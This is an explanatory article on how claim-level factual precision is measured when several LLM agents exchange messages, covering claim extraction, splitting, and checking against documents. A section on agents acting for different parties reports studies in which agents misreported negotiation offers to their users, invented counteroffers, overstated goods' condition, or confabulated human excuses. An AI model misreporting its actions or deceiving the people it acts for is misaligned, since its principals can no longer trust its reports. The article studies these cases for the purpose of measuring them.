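# How the factual reliability of claims is measured when LLM agents work together

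## What a claim-level score measures and what changes with several agents

Claim-level evaluation measures the factual reliability of a text by splitting it into claims, checking each one against a body of evidence, and reporting the share that the evidence supports. Researchers developed the method for long answers from a single large language model (LLM), and now also apply it to multi-agent systems, in which several models work through tasks and send each other messages. The score is calculated the same way for these systems, but deciding what to check a claim against is much harder, because an agent may be repeating a page that its reader never sees, repeating what another agent told it, or describing its own work.

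### Why evaluators count claims

If an evaluator must label a whole biography right or wrong, one with two false facts out of thirty gets the same label as one with twenty-eight. Judging each sentence separately can have the same problem. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into individual facts. They found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that their source supported with facts that it did not. Some earlier studies had added a label for partial support, which annotators easily disagree on. Others had required full support, so a text with two thirds of its facts right and a text with a tenth of them right both scored zero.

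Min and colleagues instead split each text into "atomic facts", short statements that carry one piece of information each. They checked every fact against a chosen source and took the share that passed. For a text $y$ with a list of facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The bracket is 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other, and $|A_y|$ is the number of facts. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. The general name for this quantity is factual precision.

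For the first measurements, the team asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of the facts in each biography, and different annotators checked those facts against the English Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, the older InstructGPT 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those models and their scores are long out of date, but studies of agents in 2026 still follow the same steps, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the procedure.

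The 58.3% is only the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and Wikipedia is sometimes wrong and often lacks the relevant information. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked unsupported, they traced one to an error in Wikipedia and three to the annotators' own mistakes. The score also gives no credit for coverage, so a model can raise it by writing less. The formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is indisputable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. The team chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they meet these assumptions reasonably well, but messages between agents meet them much less well.

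### The Aldermere bridge

In an invented example, a source document says that the Aldermere bridge opened in 1974, that a 2023 inspection found corrosion in two of its six piers, and that repairs may cost up to £4 million. A search agent finds the document and reports all of this correctly. An analyst agent reads the search agent's message and writes that repairs will cost £4 million. A writer agent reads both agents' messages and concludes that inspectors found the 1974 bridge unsafe and that repairs will cost £4 million.

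An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as search or a file system. Anthropic's shorter definition, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Several agents that exchange messages form a multi-agent system, whether they share a goal or act for different parties. A claim, also called an atomic fact, is one statement that a reader can judge true or false without the rest of the text. The reference is whatever an evaluator checks the claim against, in this case the source document. The checker is the program, model or person that decides whether the reference supports the claim. Its decision, called the verdict, is either supported, contradicted or not verifiable.

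Most checkers judge a claim by whether a text entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. In practice, they tend to apply a looser test of whether a sensible reader would conclude from the text that the claim is true. A text can entail a claim without the claim entailing the text. For example, "repairs will cost £4 million" entails "repairs may cost up to £4 million", but the second statement does not entail the first.

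The writer's conclusion contains three claims. The source supports the opening year. It does not entail that inspectors found the bridge unsafe, since corrosion in two piers may not mean that, and it does not entail the definite cost. Neither claim contradicts the source, so both are labeled not verifiable. The search agent scores 3 of 3 and the writer 1 of 3. A single verdict of "unsupported" on the writer's text would have been fair, but it would have hidden that the opening year is supported and that the analyst had already introduced the cost error. The claim-level score weights all claims equally, so a wrong opening year would lower it as much as a false alarm about a dangerous bridge. The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the text into claims.

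Min and colleagues labeled a fact "not supported" whether Wikipedia refuted it or never mentioned it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) labels the two cases separately. (Hallucination is the field's word for content that is false or unsupported.) On medical exam questions, it compares a single agent with a panel of three specialist agents and a moderator, all running DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. With the panel, the share of claims that a reference contradicted fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, while the share that no reference could support or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Both changes are small, but a two-way label would have hidden the drop in contradicted claims and shown only a slight overall rise in "not supported" claims.

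### True, faithful and consistent

A "supported" verdict can mean different things depending on what the claim is checked against. It can mean that the claim is true of the world, that it is faithful to a source the agent received, or that it is consistent with other outputs, either from the same agent on another run or from other agents. People often treat any one of these as evidence for the others, sometimes correctly.

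*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes truth from faithfulness to the source document in machine-written news summaries. One of the articles summarised was about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London and never gave the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but not in the document. Over 90% of the material that models added from outside the document was wrong, so unfaithfulness is a decent warning sign of falsehood, at least for the summarisers of 2020. Later work on agents keeps this distinction. In the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), factuality concerns verifiable facts about the world and faithfulness concerns the user's input. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) extends faithfulness to include what the agent has observed in its environment.

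Each property can occur alone. If a second run of that summariser had written "2015", the first run's "2016" would be true but unfaithful to the article and inconsistent with the other run. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a real case from February 2025 in which a claim was only faithful. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The summary matched its source, but the source was a joke, and a run that had used an ordinary page about computing would have contradicted the summary.

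Claims that are consistent but neither true nor supported by a document are probably the most awkward case for anyone who wants to measure reliability with little effort. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in equivalent words, every time it is asked. To meet this definition, 15 further answers, drawn with some randomness, must all agree with the model's default answer.

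FActScore does not fit this scheme neatly. The models it scored had not received the Wikipedia page, so the score uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the world and does not measure faithfulness. In the Aldermere example, the source document is both the provided source and the stand-in for the world, which works only as long as the document is right.

### Four ways of arranging agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) classifies multi-agent systems by which agents pass information to which others. This is the property that matters for measurement because it determines what each agent could have known when it wrote a claim. Four arrangements are common: a lead agent with subagents, a chain, a debate, and agents that act for different parties.

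A lead agent plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how each subagent works in its own context window (the text that a model can take in at once) and returns "distilled findings". This keeps the lead agent's own window free, but it also means that the lead agent receives claims without a visible source. For example, it reads that two of six piers are corroded but never reads the inspection report. A checker that has only the lead agent's inputs can establish that the final text matches what the subagent wrote, but not whether the subagent read the report correctly. Checking that requires the subagent's log, which records its tool calls and their results. Anthropic warns that critical details are often "lost or summarized away" after several handoffs through the lead agent, and qualifiers such as "may" and "up to"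 are the kind of detail that can be lost.

The Aldermere agents roughly form a chain, in which each agent's output is the next agent's input. The writer copied the cost figure faithfully from the analyst, so the cost claim passes when checked against the analyst's message, but it fails when checked against the source document. A chain can therefore deliver an unsupported claim even if only one agent misreports its input. For this reason, *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares each agent's version of an unsupported claim with the original one.

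Debate adds repetition, because several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In the debate that Jang and colleagues set up, three agents exchanged answers over two rounds before a further agent wrote the final version. In their panel, a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of three specialists supported independently. Requiring agreement can remove errors that the agents don't share, but all the agents in a system used the same model, so they may well share their errors. Testing three such systems with four models on three clinical tasks gave 36 comparisons with a single agent. The hallucination rate of the stated reasoning clearly differed in twelve of them. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. The multi-agent systems did better on the task itself in 23 of the 36 comparisons,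 so counting only right answers would have made adding agents look like a fairly reliable improvement.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) computes a claim-level rate for each agent in each round, and warns that repeated exposure to unsupported claims can make a whole group overconfident. The figure of £4 million appears three times in the Aldermere messages, but all three agents relied on the same document and two of them misread it, so the three mentions are not independent confirmation.

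### Claims about other agents

Agents that read each other's messages also quote and dispute them, and a checker built for single answers can badly misjudge those statements. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) reports this mistake in his own earlier work. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. Rodrigues compared teams that exchanged no messages with teams in which every agent saw everything the others wrote. An LLM judge flagged any statement incompatible with the true facts. The rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with full sharing, and Rodrigues originally interpreted the rise as one agent's error spreading to the others, which he called contamination.

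The trouble is a sentence such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". It mentions a wrong city and asserts nothing false, yet the judge counted it. For the new analysis, three LLM judges labelled each fact in 1,832 saved outputs according to whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own or attributed it to someone else. If $H_A$ is the rate of wrong values asserted and $H_T$ the rate of wrong values attributed, then the old judge had been measuring their sum:

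$$H_M = H_A + H_T$$

Full sharing gives agents far more of each other's statements to report, so $H_T$ goes up even if no agent adopts the error. When the new judges scored the outputs, sharing raised $H_M$ by 0.200 but had no detectable effect on $H_A$ (−0.021, 95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of 50 outputs from the planner and the advisor under full sharing, none asserted the wrong destination and 49 attributed it to another agent or source.

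This result does not show that errors never spread in such teams. It rests on ten trials with full sharing, the prompts told the agents to flag discrepancies, and no human has yet checked the judges' labels. When the agents ran on a Llama model, they adopted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs. The lesson about measurement still seems safe, because "the analyst puts repairs at £4 million" is a true claim about the analyst.

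### Agents that act for different parties

When agents buy, sell or negotiate for different people, each holds information that the others lack, and some have a reason to misstate it. The people they act for may see very little of the messages between them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in which, in some conditions, an agent could consult a simulated user who did not see the messages to the other side. One agent told its user that the other party had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Others reported a counteroffer that they had never sent. Agents misreported the negotiation, which here includes leaving out an important alternative, in about 13% of the runs with a user, and the rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misreporting had almost no correlation with how much money the agent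 won, so an evaluation of outcomes alone would miss it. Such claims can be checked only against the message history, not against an outside source such as an encyclopedia.

A seller's claim about goods has to be checked against the actual state of the goods. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market and stores the real condition of every item separately from the seller's listing. If a seller agent lists a phone as "like new" and the stored condition is "good", the claim is false, regardless of what the buyer thought of it. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers had committed to were confirmed as completed even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated. In a related experiment in *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents rewrote the descriptions of software tools to attract buyer agents. The descriptions became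 less accurate as the sellers competed, when checked against the tools' recorded outputs.

This is easy in a simulator, because its designers decided what is true. Outside a simulator, there may be no record to check a claim against. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals in the version of the market that counted. One agent excused a late reply by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. An agent has no home to move into, and no document exists for checking the claim.

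### Which reference a claim needs

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that every judgement of this kind depends on three choices, often unstated: what counts as the world for the task, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. These choices are usually obvious with one model and one document, but with several agents they vary from claim to claim within a single message, so a checker has to determine what each claim is about before looking anything up.

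| The claim is about | Example | Reference | A study that checks such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | "The Aldermere bridge opened in 1974." | An outside record that the evaluator trusts | Min and colleagues, with Wikipedia |
| A supplied document | "The report describes corrosion in two of six piers." | That document | Jang and colleagues, with hospital discharge notes |
| The agent's own actions | "I searched for later inspections and found none." | The log of tool calls and results | Pan and colleagues, for counteroffers never sent |
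| Another agent's words | "The analyst puts repairs at £4 million." | The stored messages | Pan and colleagues, for misreported offers |
| Another agent's state | "The contractor's agent has a crew free in March." | The simulator's state, or records that the other party holds | Wang and colleagues, for ownership and condition of goods |

Checking one sentence can require two of these references. "I searched for later inspections and found none" is a claim about a search, and the log shows whether the search took place and what it returned. Most readers will also take the sentence to mean that no later inspection exists. That is a claim about the world, and an empty search result is only weak evidence for it.

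## Splitting agent messages into claims

A prompted LLM usually extracts the claims from agents' messages before a checker looks them up. It is not obvious which claims to extract, and in a study of agents running a vending-machine business, the judges disagreed mostly over this choice. Extraction has five steps: selecting the sentences that contain something checkable, resolving ambiguity, splitting the sentences into claims, rewriting each claim so that it can stand alone, and removing duplicates. Many methods merge or skip some of these steps.

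### From a message to a list of claims

Suppose the Aldermere writer's message reads: "The picture is worrying. Inspectors found the 1974 bridge unsafe, and repairs will cost £4 million." Selection drops the first sentence because no source could show it to be true or false. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,907 sentences from Chinese answers into facts, opinions, instructions and others, and 2,484 were facts. The share of facts is probably lower in agent messages, since agents also send each other requests and plans. When a sentence mixes fact and opinion, *TriQua* (2026) prompts for "only the factual core".

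"The 1974 bridge" is slightly ambiguous, because builders might have started or finished it that year. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give ambiguity its own stage in their extraction method, Claimify. An LLM looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the context. Here they would, because the search agent's message gives 1974 as the opening year. If readers would not agree, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. With the three models tested, this happened to at most 5.4% of sentences. Discarding is reasonable for a fact-checker that should not invent a meaning, but it lets an agent keep doubtful statements out of its score by writing vaguely.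 Evaluators of agents should therefore report the number of sentences discarded as ambiguous next to the score.

Splitting the remaining sentence gives three claims: the bridge opened in 1974, inspectors found the bridge unsafe, and repairs will cost £4 million. None of them includes the bridge's name, so the next step, decontextualisation, adds "Aldermere" to each. It might also turn the second claim into "Inspectors found the Aldermere bridge unsafe [in the 2023 inspection]". Claimify uses brackets to mark words that the extractor inferred. The writer never mentioned 2023, so the brackets show that any mistake in the year is the extractor's.

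Without the last step, an error in the cost would count twice if the writer repeated it in a closing summary. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) tested a filter that keeps only distinct, informative claims. The filter cut the most finely split lists from about 43 claims per biography to 24. With the standard FActScore checker, it lowered average scores by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on how the claims had been prepared.

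*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) groups two claims as duplicates if either one entails the other. Under this rule, "repairs will cost £4 million" and "repairs may cost up to £4 million" are duplicates, and merging them would erase the analyst's error. It is safer to merge claims only when each entails the other and both appear in the same message. Copies in different agents' messages should stay, because they show which agents repeated which claims.

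### What the main methods keep and discard

FActScore's original prompt extracts everything and leaves pronouns as they are. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the modifiers needed to identify it. The extractor replaces pronouns using up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it. It ignores advice, fiction and opinion. The number of claims per sentence ranged from 0.03 in creative stories to 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books, so the filter seems to respond to the kind of text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adopts this extraction procedure directly.

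Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with those of SAFE, an earlier method that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. A large win was likely because the instructions asked for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce. The raters' comments are perhaps more informative. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place," from a sentence praising Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

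Rewriting a claim can add false information to it. In an example from Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, the claim "He began his wrestling career" was true of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the rewritten version also gave him another wrestler's real name, and the checker rejected it. Their method, DnDScore, has the checker judge the short claim, with the rewritten one as context. They scored the same biographies, written by 12 models, with different combinations of splitting, rewriting and checking. The average score ranged from 33.0% for bare claims to 61.5%. In one direct comparison, adding context changed 17% of the verdicts, almost all from unsupported to supported. Pronouns explain part of this, since it is hard to confirm that "she" has appeared in several television series without knowing who "she" is. The team defends the new verdicts with examples but reports no measured error rate,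 so the higher scores may not be more accurate.

In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) prompt the extractor in their system, HallDetect, to copy claims exactly, even implausible or contradictory ones, because a model that paraphrases may silently correct the error that the checker should find. However, copying often leaves pronouns unresolved, so a claim about "he" can seem to contradict a passage about somebody else. The team identifies unresolved pronouns as the main bottleneck. They did not compare copying with rewriting, so their reason for copying is plausible but untested.

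| Method | Keeps | Discards | What the checker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Events and states, with their modifiers | Advice, fiction, opinion | The rewritten claim |
| Claimify | Verifiable content with a clear meaning | Opinion, and sentences that stay ambiguous | The rewritten claim, with inferred words in brackets |
| DnDScore | Everything stated, in very small pieces | Nothing by design | The small claim and a version with context |
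| HallDetect | The original wording, including errors | Anything beyond ten claims per text | The copied claim |

An evaluator can rewrite a claim and also keep the original wording. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for questions about scientific papers, extracts the exact words behind each rewritten claim, and so does the extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of tool use. For agent messages, this seems well worth the small extra effort, because a reviewer can then see whether an error came from the agent or from the extractor.

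### Measuring the quality of extraction

A message should entail every claim extracted from it. In a case Huang describes, a biography gives the wrong birth date but the extractor writes down the right one, so the model gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, recommend deleting every claim that its source sentence does not support. With their own splitting method, this removed an average of 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography.

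Coverage is the reverse requirement, that the claims include everything checkable in the message. If an extractor missed the opening year in the writer's sentence, the score would fall from 1 of 3 to 0 of 2, even though the sentence was the same. Metropolitansky and Larson measure coverage by listing the separate pieces of information in a sentence, labelling each as verifiable or not, and checking whether the extracted claims include the verifiable pieces and leave out the rest.

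One way to test decontextualisation is to check whether missing context would change a claim's verdict. The evaluator writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both versions, and compares the verdicts. Suppose a text describes John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is readable alone, but a search might find him opposing regulation of something else. A human judge would probably pass this claim, but comparing the verdicts would reveal that it lacks necessary context.

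Atomicity, the requirement that a claim contain only one fact, is harder to measure because it has no clear end point. As Metropolitansky and Larson point out, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, but one could go on to extract "California exists". They therefore leave atomicity out of their evaluation. Huang includes it indirectly. DecMetrics has one measure for completeness and one for correctness, which roughly match coverage and entailment, and a third that rewards many distinct claims. After sorting the claims into groups $C$ that overlap in meaning, it calculates

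$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C) \log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in group $C$. Three distinct claims score 1.10 with natural logarithms, adding a repeat of one of them lowers this to 1.04, and an unsplit message scores 0. The measure is useless alone. The highest value in Huang's comparison, 2.62, went to a small Llama model whose claims were correct only 11% of the time.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences in those answers, and 63% contained a factual claim. GPT-4o ran Claimify and its competitors, and also judged the claims using separate prompts. In the table, DnD is the splitting and rewriting prompt used in DnDScore. The last column gives the share of claims for which missing context did no harm when Google was used to find evidence.

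| Method | Claims | Entailed by the source | Verifiable elements included | Unverifiable elements left out | Context adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify captured as much of the verifiable content as SAFE did and included far less unverifiable content. VeriScore missed almost half of the verifiable content. The differences in the last column are small. Most of Claimify's advantage came from its selection stage. Removing that stage lowered a combined coverage score from 83.7% to 54.4%, while removing the ambiguity stage lowered it to 75.9%. These are the designers' own results on a single dataset. The figures for elements cover only the 81% of sentences where GPT-4o and the annotators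 agreed on whether there was anything to verify. When the designers checked 80 claims by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o about entailment in five cases.

LLMs now extract claims from ordinary prose fairly faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 answers. They found one factual error and 13 claims that did not make sense on their own. People and models differ more over how many claims a sentence contains. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 of the remaining 66.

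### How finely to split

The writer's sentence can score 0%, 33% or 50% against the same source, depending on how the extractor splits it. If the extractor splits it only at "and", both claims fail because each contains an unsupported part. Making the opening year a separate claim gives 1 supported claim out of 3. Adding "inspectors examined the bridge", which the sentence implies, gives 2 out of 4. An agent can raise its score by padding its text with trivial claims, but the score would vary even if no agent did this.

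Wanner, Ebner and colleagues observed the same effect on real text. They ran six splitting methods on the same biographies, and the FActScore changed with the method. The number of claims supported by the source sentence ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. They prefer the method with the highest number, because small claims show exactly where an error is. Huang objects that a splitter could raise this number by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claims. The examples in the prompt seemed to influence the result more than the wording of the instruction, so an evaluator who wants comparable scores needs to keep the examples fixed too.

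Some evidence suggests that splitting helps a checker notice errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes compound claims that passed on partial evidence because they had not been split. HallDetect, which splits summaries into claims, flagged 96% to 100% of unfaithful news summaries, while the same entailment model applied to whole summaries flagged 52%. However, only 58% to 64% of HallDetect's flags were correct, compared with 83% for the model on whole summaries. HallDetect also divides the source document into passages of several sizes, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

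Several other studies found little or no benefit from splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a family of small checkers, reports a test that split each claim into facts, typically two to four, and counted the claim as supported only if every fact passed. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, the results for specialised checkers were mixed, and the cost rose two to four times. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. Huang later extended the comparison to a small splitting model trained with the DecMetrics measures as rewards. With GPT-4's splits, three of seven checkers improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. With the small model's splits, all seven got worse.

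*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim is another chance for an extraction or search error. Splitting therefore tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones) from 54.8% to 56.9% for a weak checker and lowered it from 80.0% to 71.1% for a MiniCheck model. The extraction errors were lost context, vague references, needless fragments and altered meaning. FActScore's prompt tended to over-split, while VeriScore's tended to omit context.

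Revising the split claims can repair some of this damage. When GPT-4o-mini checked ChatGPT answers, FActScore's splitting lowered balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, but accuracy rose to 67.0% after an LLM reviewed the list of claims for these kinds of errors and revised it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps only when each small claim comes with evidence that matches it, and can do harm when every claim gets the same evidence.

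Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, train a small model to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. They define atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so one fact gives 0 and four facts give 2. Different checkers were most confident at different atomicities, one at 0 and another at 2. The splitting model gets a reward whenever a split makes the checker more confident. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only for compound claims from PerplexityAI. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose but accuracy generally did not. In one setting with four facts per claim, accuracy was 0.65, against 0.84 with FActScore's splitting. This suggests that rewarding confidence can teach the splitter to produce claims that the checker gets wrong with high confidence.

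Most of these tests measure whether splitting improves a single verdict on a whole text, which is hard to get right when the text has many claims. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will accept all nine claims in a fully supported text only 63% of the time. Splitting is still worthwhile for agent messages, because an evaluator of a multi-agent system mainly wants to know which claim failed and where it came from. Each claim should contain about one fact, and the splitter should leave out empty claims such as "the bridge is a bridge". The evaluator should use the same splitter for every system and publish the number of claims with the score.

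### Rules for messages between agents

All of these methods come from work on text written for human readers. Agent messages need some additional rules, most of which are untested.

When an agent writes "as you said earlier, repairs will cost £4 million", the extractor has to identify who "you" refers to and find the earlier message, which may be far outside VeriScore's window of three sentences. The extractor should receive the sender, the recipient and the message history, and replace "you" with the name of the agent it refers to. No study has tested how much history is enough. A longer history takes more compute to process and gives the extractor more wrong candidates for each pronoun.

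The example also reports what another agent said, and reported speech contains two claims. "The search agent found that two piers are corroded" means that the search agent reported corrosion, which can be checked against the stored messages, and that the piers are corroded, which must be checked against the source document. The extractor should list both claims and mark whether the writer asserts the inner one or only attributes it. By using "found" rather than "claims", the writer asserts that the piers are corroded. Only asserted claims should count towards the writer's factual precision, as in Rodrigues's corrected analysis of the trip-planning agents. The exact rule for splitting reported speech has not been tested separately.

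Sometimes a sentence doesn't make clear where a reported statement ends. In "the search agent reported corrosion in two piers, showing that the bridge is unsafe", the claim that the bridge is unsafe could be the search agent's or the writer's. Claimify's ambiguity stage checks for this pattern, in which an author's interpretation follows a reported statement. With agents, the extractor can read the original message. In this example, the search agent wrote nothing about safety, so the writer is responsible for that claim on either reading.

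The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) removes hedges but preserves quantities, negation and time, whereas the one in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires every qualifier to appear in some claim. Removing "may" from the search agent's "repairs may cost up to £4 million" would turn a correct report into an unsupported one, and the agent would lose a point. The better rule is to keep any word that affects what would make the claim true, such as "may", "about" or "up to", and to drop phrases such as "it is worth noting". "I think" can go into a separate field as a sign of confidence. This rule is also untested, and because hedged claims are easier to support, an agent could raise its score by hedging everything. Reporting the share of hedged claims would make that visible.

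"I will look for later inspections" is a plan, so it is neither true nor false when the agent writes it. The extractor should leave plans and promises out of factual precision but store them, so that an evaluator can compare them with the log when the run ends. To identify them, it should check whether the sentence is about what the agent itself will do. The future tense is not a reliable sign, because "repairs will cost £4 million" is a forecast that a document can support or fail to support. The request "Find out why the bridge closed" asserts nothing directly, but a subagent will probably take the closure as a fact, so the extractor should list the closure as a claim and mark it as presupposed. Neither the rule for plans nor the rule for requests has been tested in an experiment.

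Splitting tables and JSON (a text format for structured data) into claims hardly requires an LLM. Ordinary code can turn each filled cell or field into one claim by combining the value with its row, column heading and unit. An empty field should produce no claim, since it may mean zero, unknown or not applicable. A field such as "status: complete" is a claim about the agent's own work and has to be checked against the log. List items should stay with the line that introduces them, because Claimify can misread an item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" when that line falls outside its window. Structured formats can also remove hedges before extraction. For example, a field named "repair cost" that accepts only a number can't record "up to". An evaluator should therefore compare such fields with the message or document that supplied the value. Nobody has tested these rules on agent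 messages. Scoring tables separately from prose seems prudent, because in a combined score 200 correct cells would hide a false statement in the paragraph below the table.

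## Checking claims against documents, the web and cited sources

A checker finds evidence, compares it with the claim, and returns a verdict. It can make mistakes in either of the first two steps. For example, a writer agent might claim that inspectors found the Aldermere bridge unsafe in 2023. If the evaluator supplies the source document, the checker only has to find the passage about the inspection. Otherwise it has to search, and it may find a news page about the repair bill that never mentions an inspection. Even with the right passage, the checker may mistake a report of corrosion in two piers for a finding that the bridge was unsafe.

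An evaluator who stores the passage with each verdict can later tell whether an error came from the search or the judge. If a claim was wrongly marked "not supported" and the stored passage is the wrong one, the search needs improvement; otherwise, the judge does.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

Either a small entailment model or a prompted LLM usually compares the claim with the evidence. An entailment model takes the two texts together and outputs one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neither. It is trained on labelled pairs of texts, often several hundred thousand. It needs very little compute and always returns the same label for the same pair, but gives no reason for it. An LLM judge receives the same two texts with written definitions of the labels. It can explain its verdict and needs no training examples, but each claim requires at least one call to a large model,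 and often several, because the judge's answers vary.

Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, compared the two on SciHal 2025, a contest in spotting unsupported claims in the answers of an academic research assistant. Each claim came with the reference the assistant had used. The scores are weighted F1, a weighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, with a maximum of 1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the checker's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

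| Checker | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Three small entailment models, majority vote | 0.60 |
| DeBERTa (small), trained on disputed claims | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa (small), trained on undisputed claims | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on disputed claims | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted to split the claim first | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, majority of ten answers | 0.43 |

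The small models won by an apparently clear margin on a test that favoured them. The organisers collected one label for each claim from an expert and one from an LLM-based detector, and the test set contained only claims on which the two disagreed. This excluded most claims that an LLM judges correctly. The best small models had also been trained on disputed claims of the same kind. Without that training, DeBERTa scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are also old models by now, so newer LLMs may have closed the gap.

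The prompted LLMs applied the definitions in the prompt literally. When a reference supported a claim only by implication, they tended to answer "unverifiable", although the annotators had often accepted such claims. Splitting the claim into parts first made DeepSeek-R1 even stricter, because one missing detail was enough for the whole claim to fail. The trained models had learned to label claims as the annotators did, apparently including their inconsistencies. Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims with different labels in the data, especially where a reference didn't address the claim and the annotator had to choose between "unverifiable" and "contradiction". Part of the trained models' measured accuracy therefore comes from imitating one group of annotators, and may not carry over to messages between agents.

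LLM judges also raise false alarms. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested their judge against human annotations of answers to questions about images. The judge found 78% of the contradictions that the annotators had marked, but only 63% of the contradictions it flagged were correct. An evaluator should label a sample of claims from their own agents and test the checkers on it before trusting a published ranking.

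### SAFE and search-based checking

FActScore's checker used only Wikipedia. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches the web instead. Most later search-based checkers follow its procedure or are compared with it.

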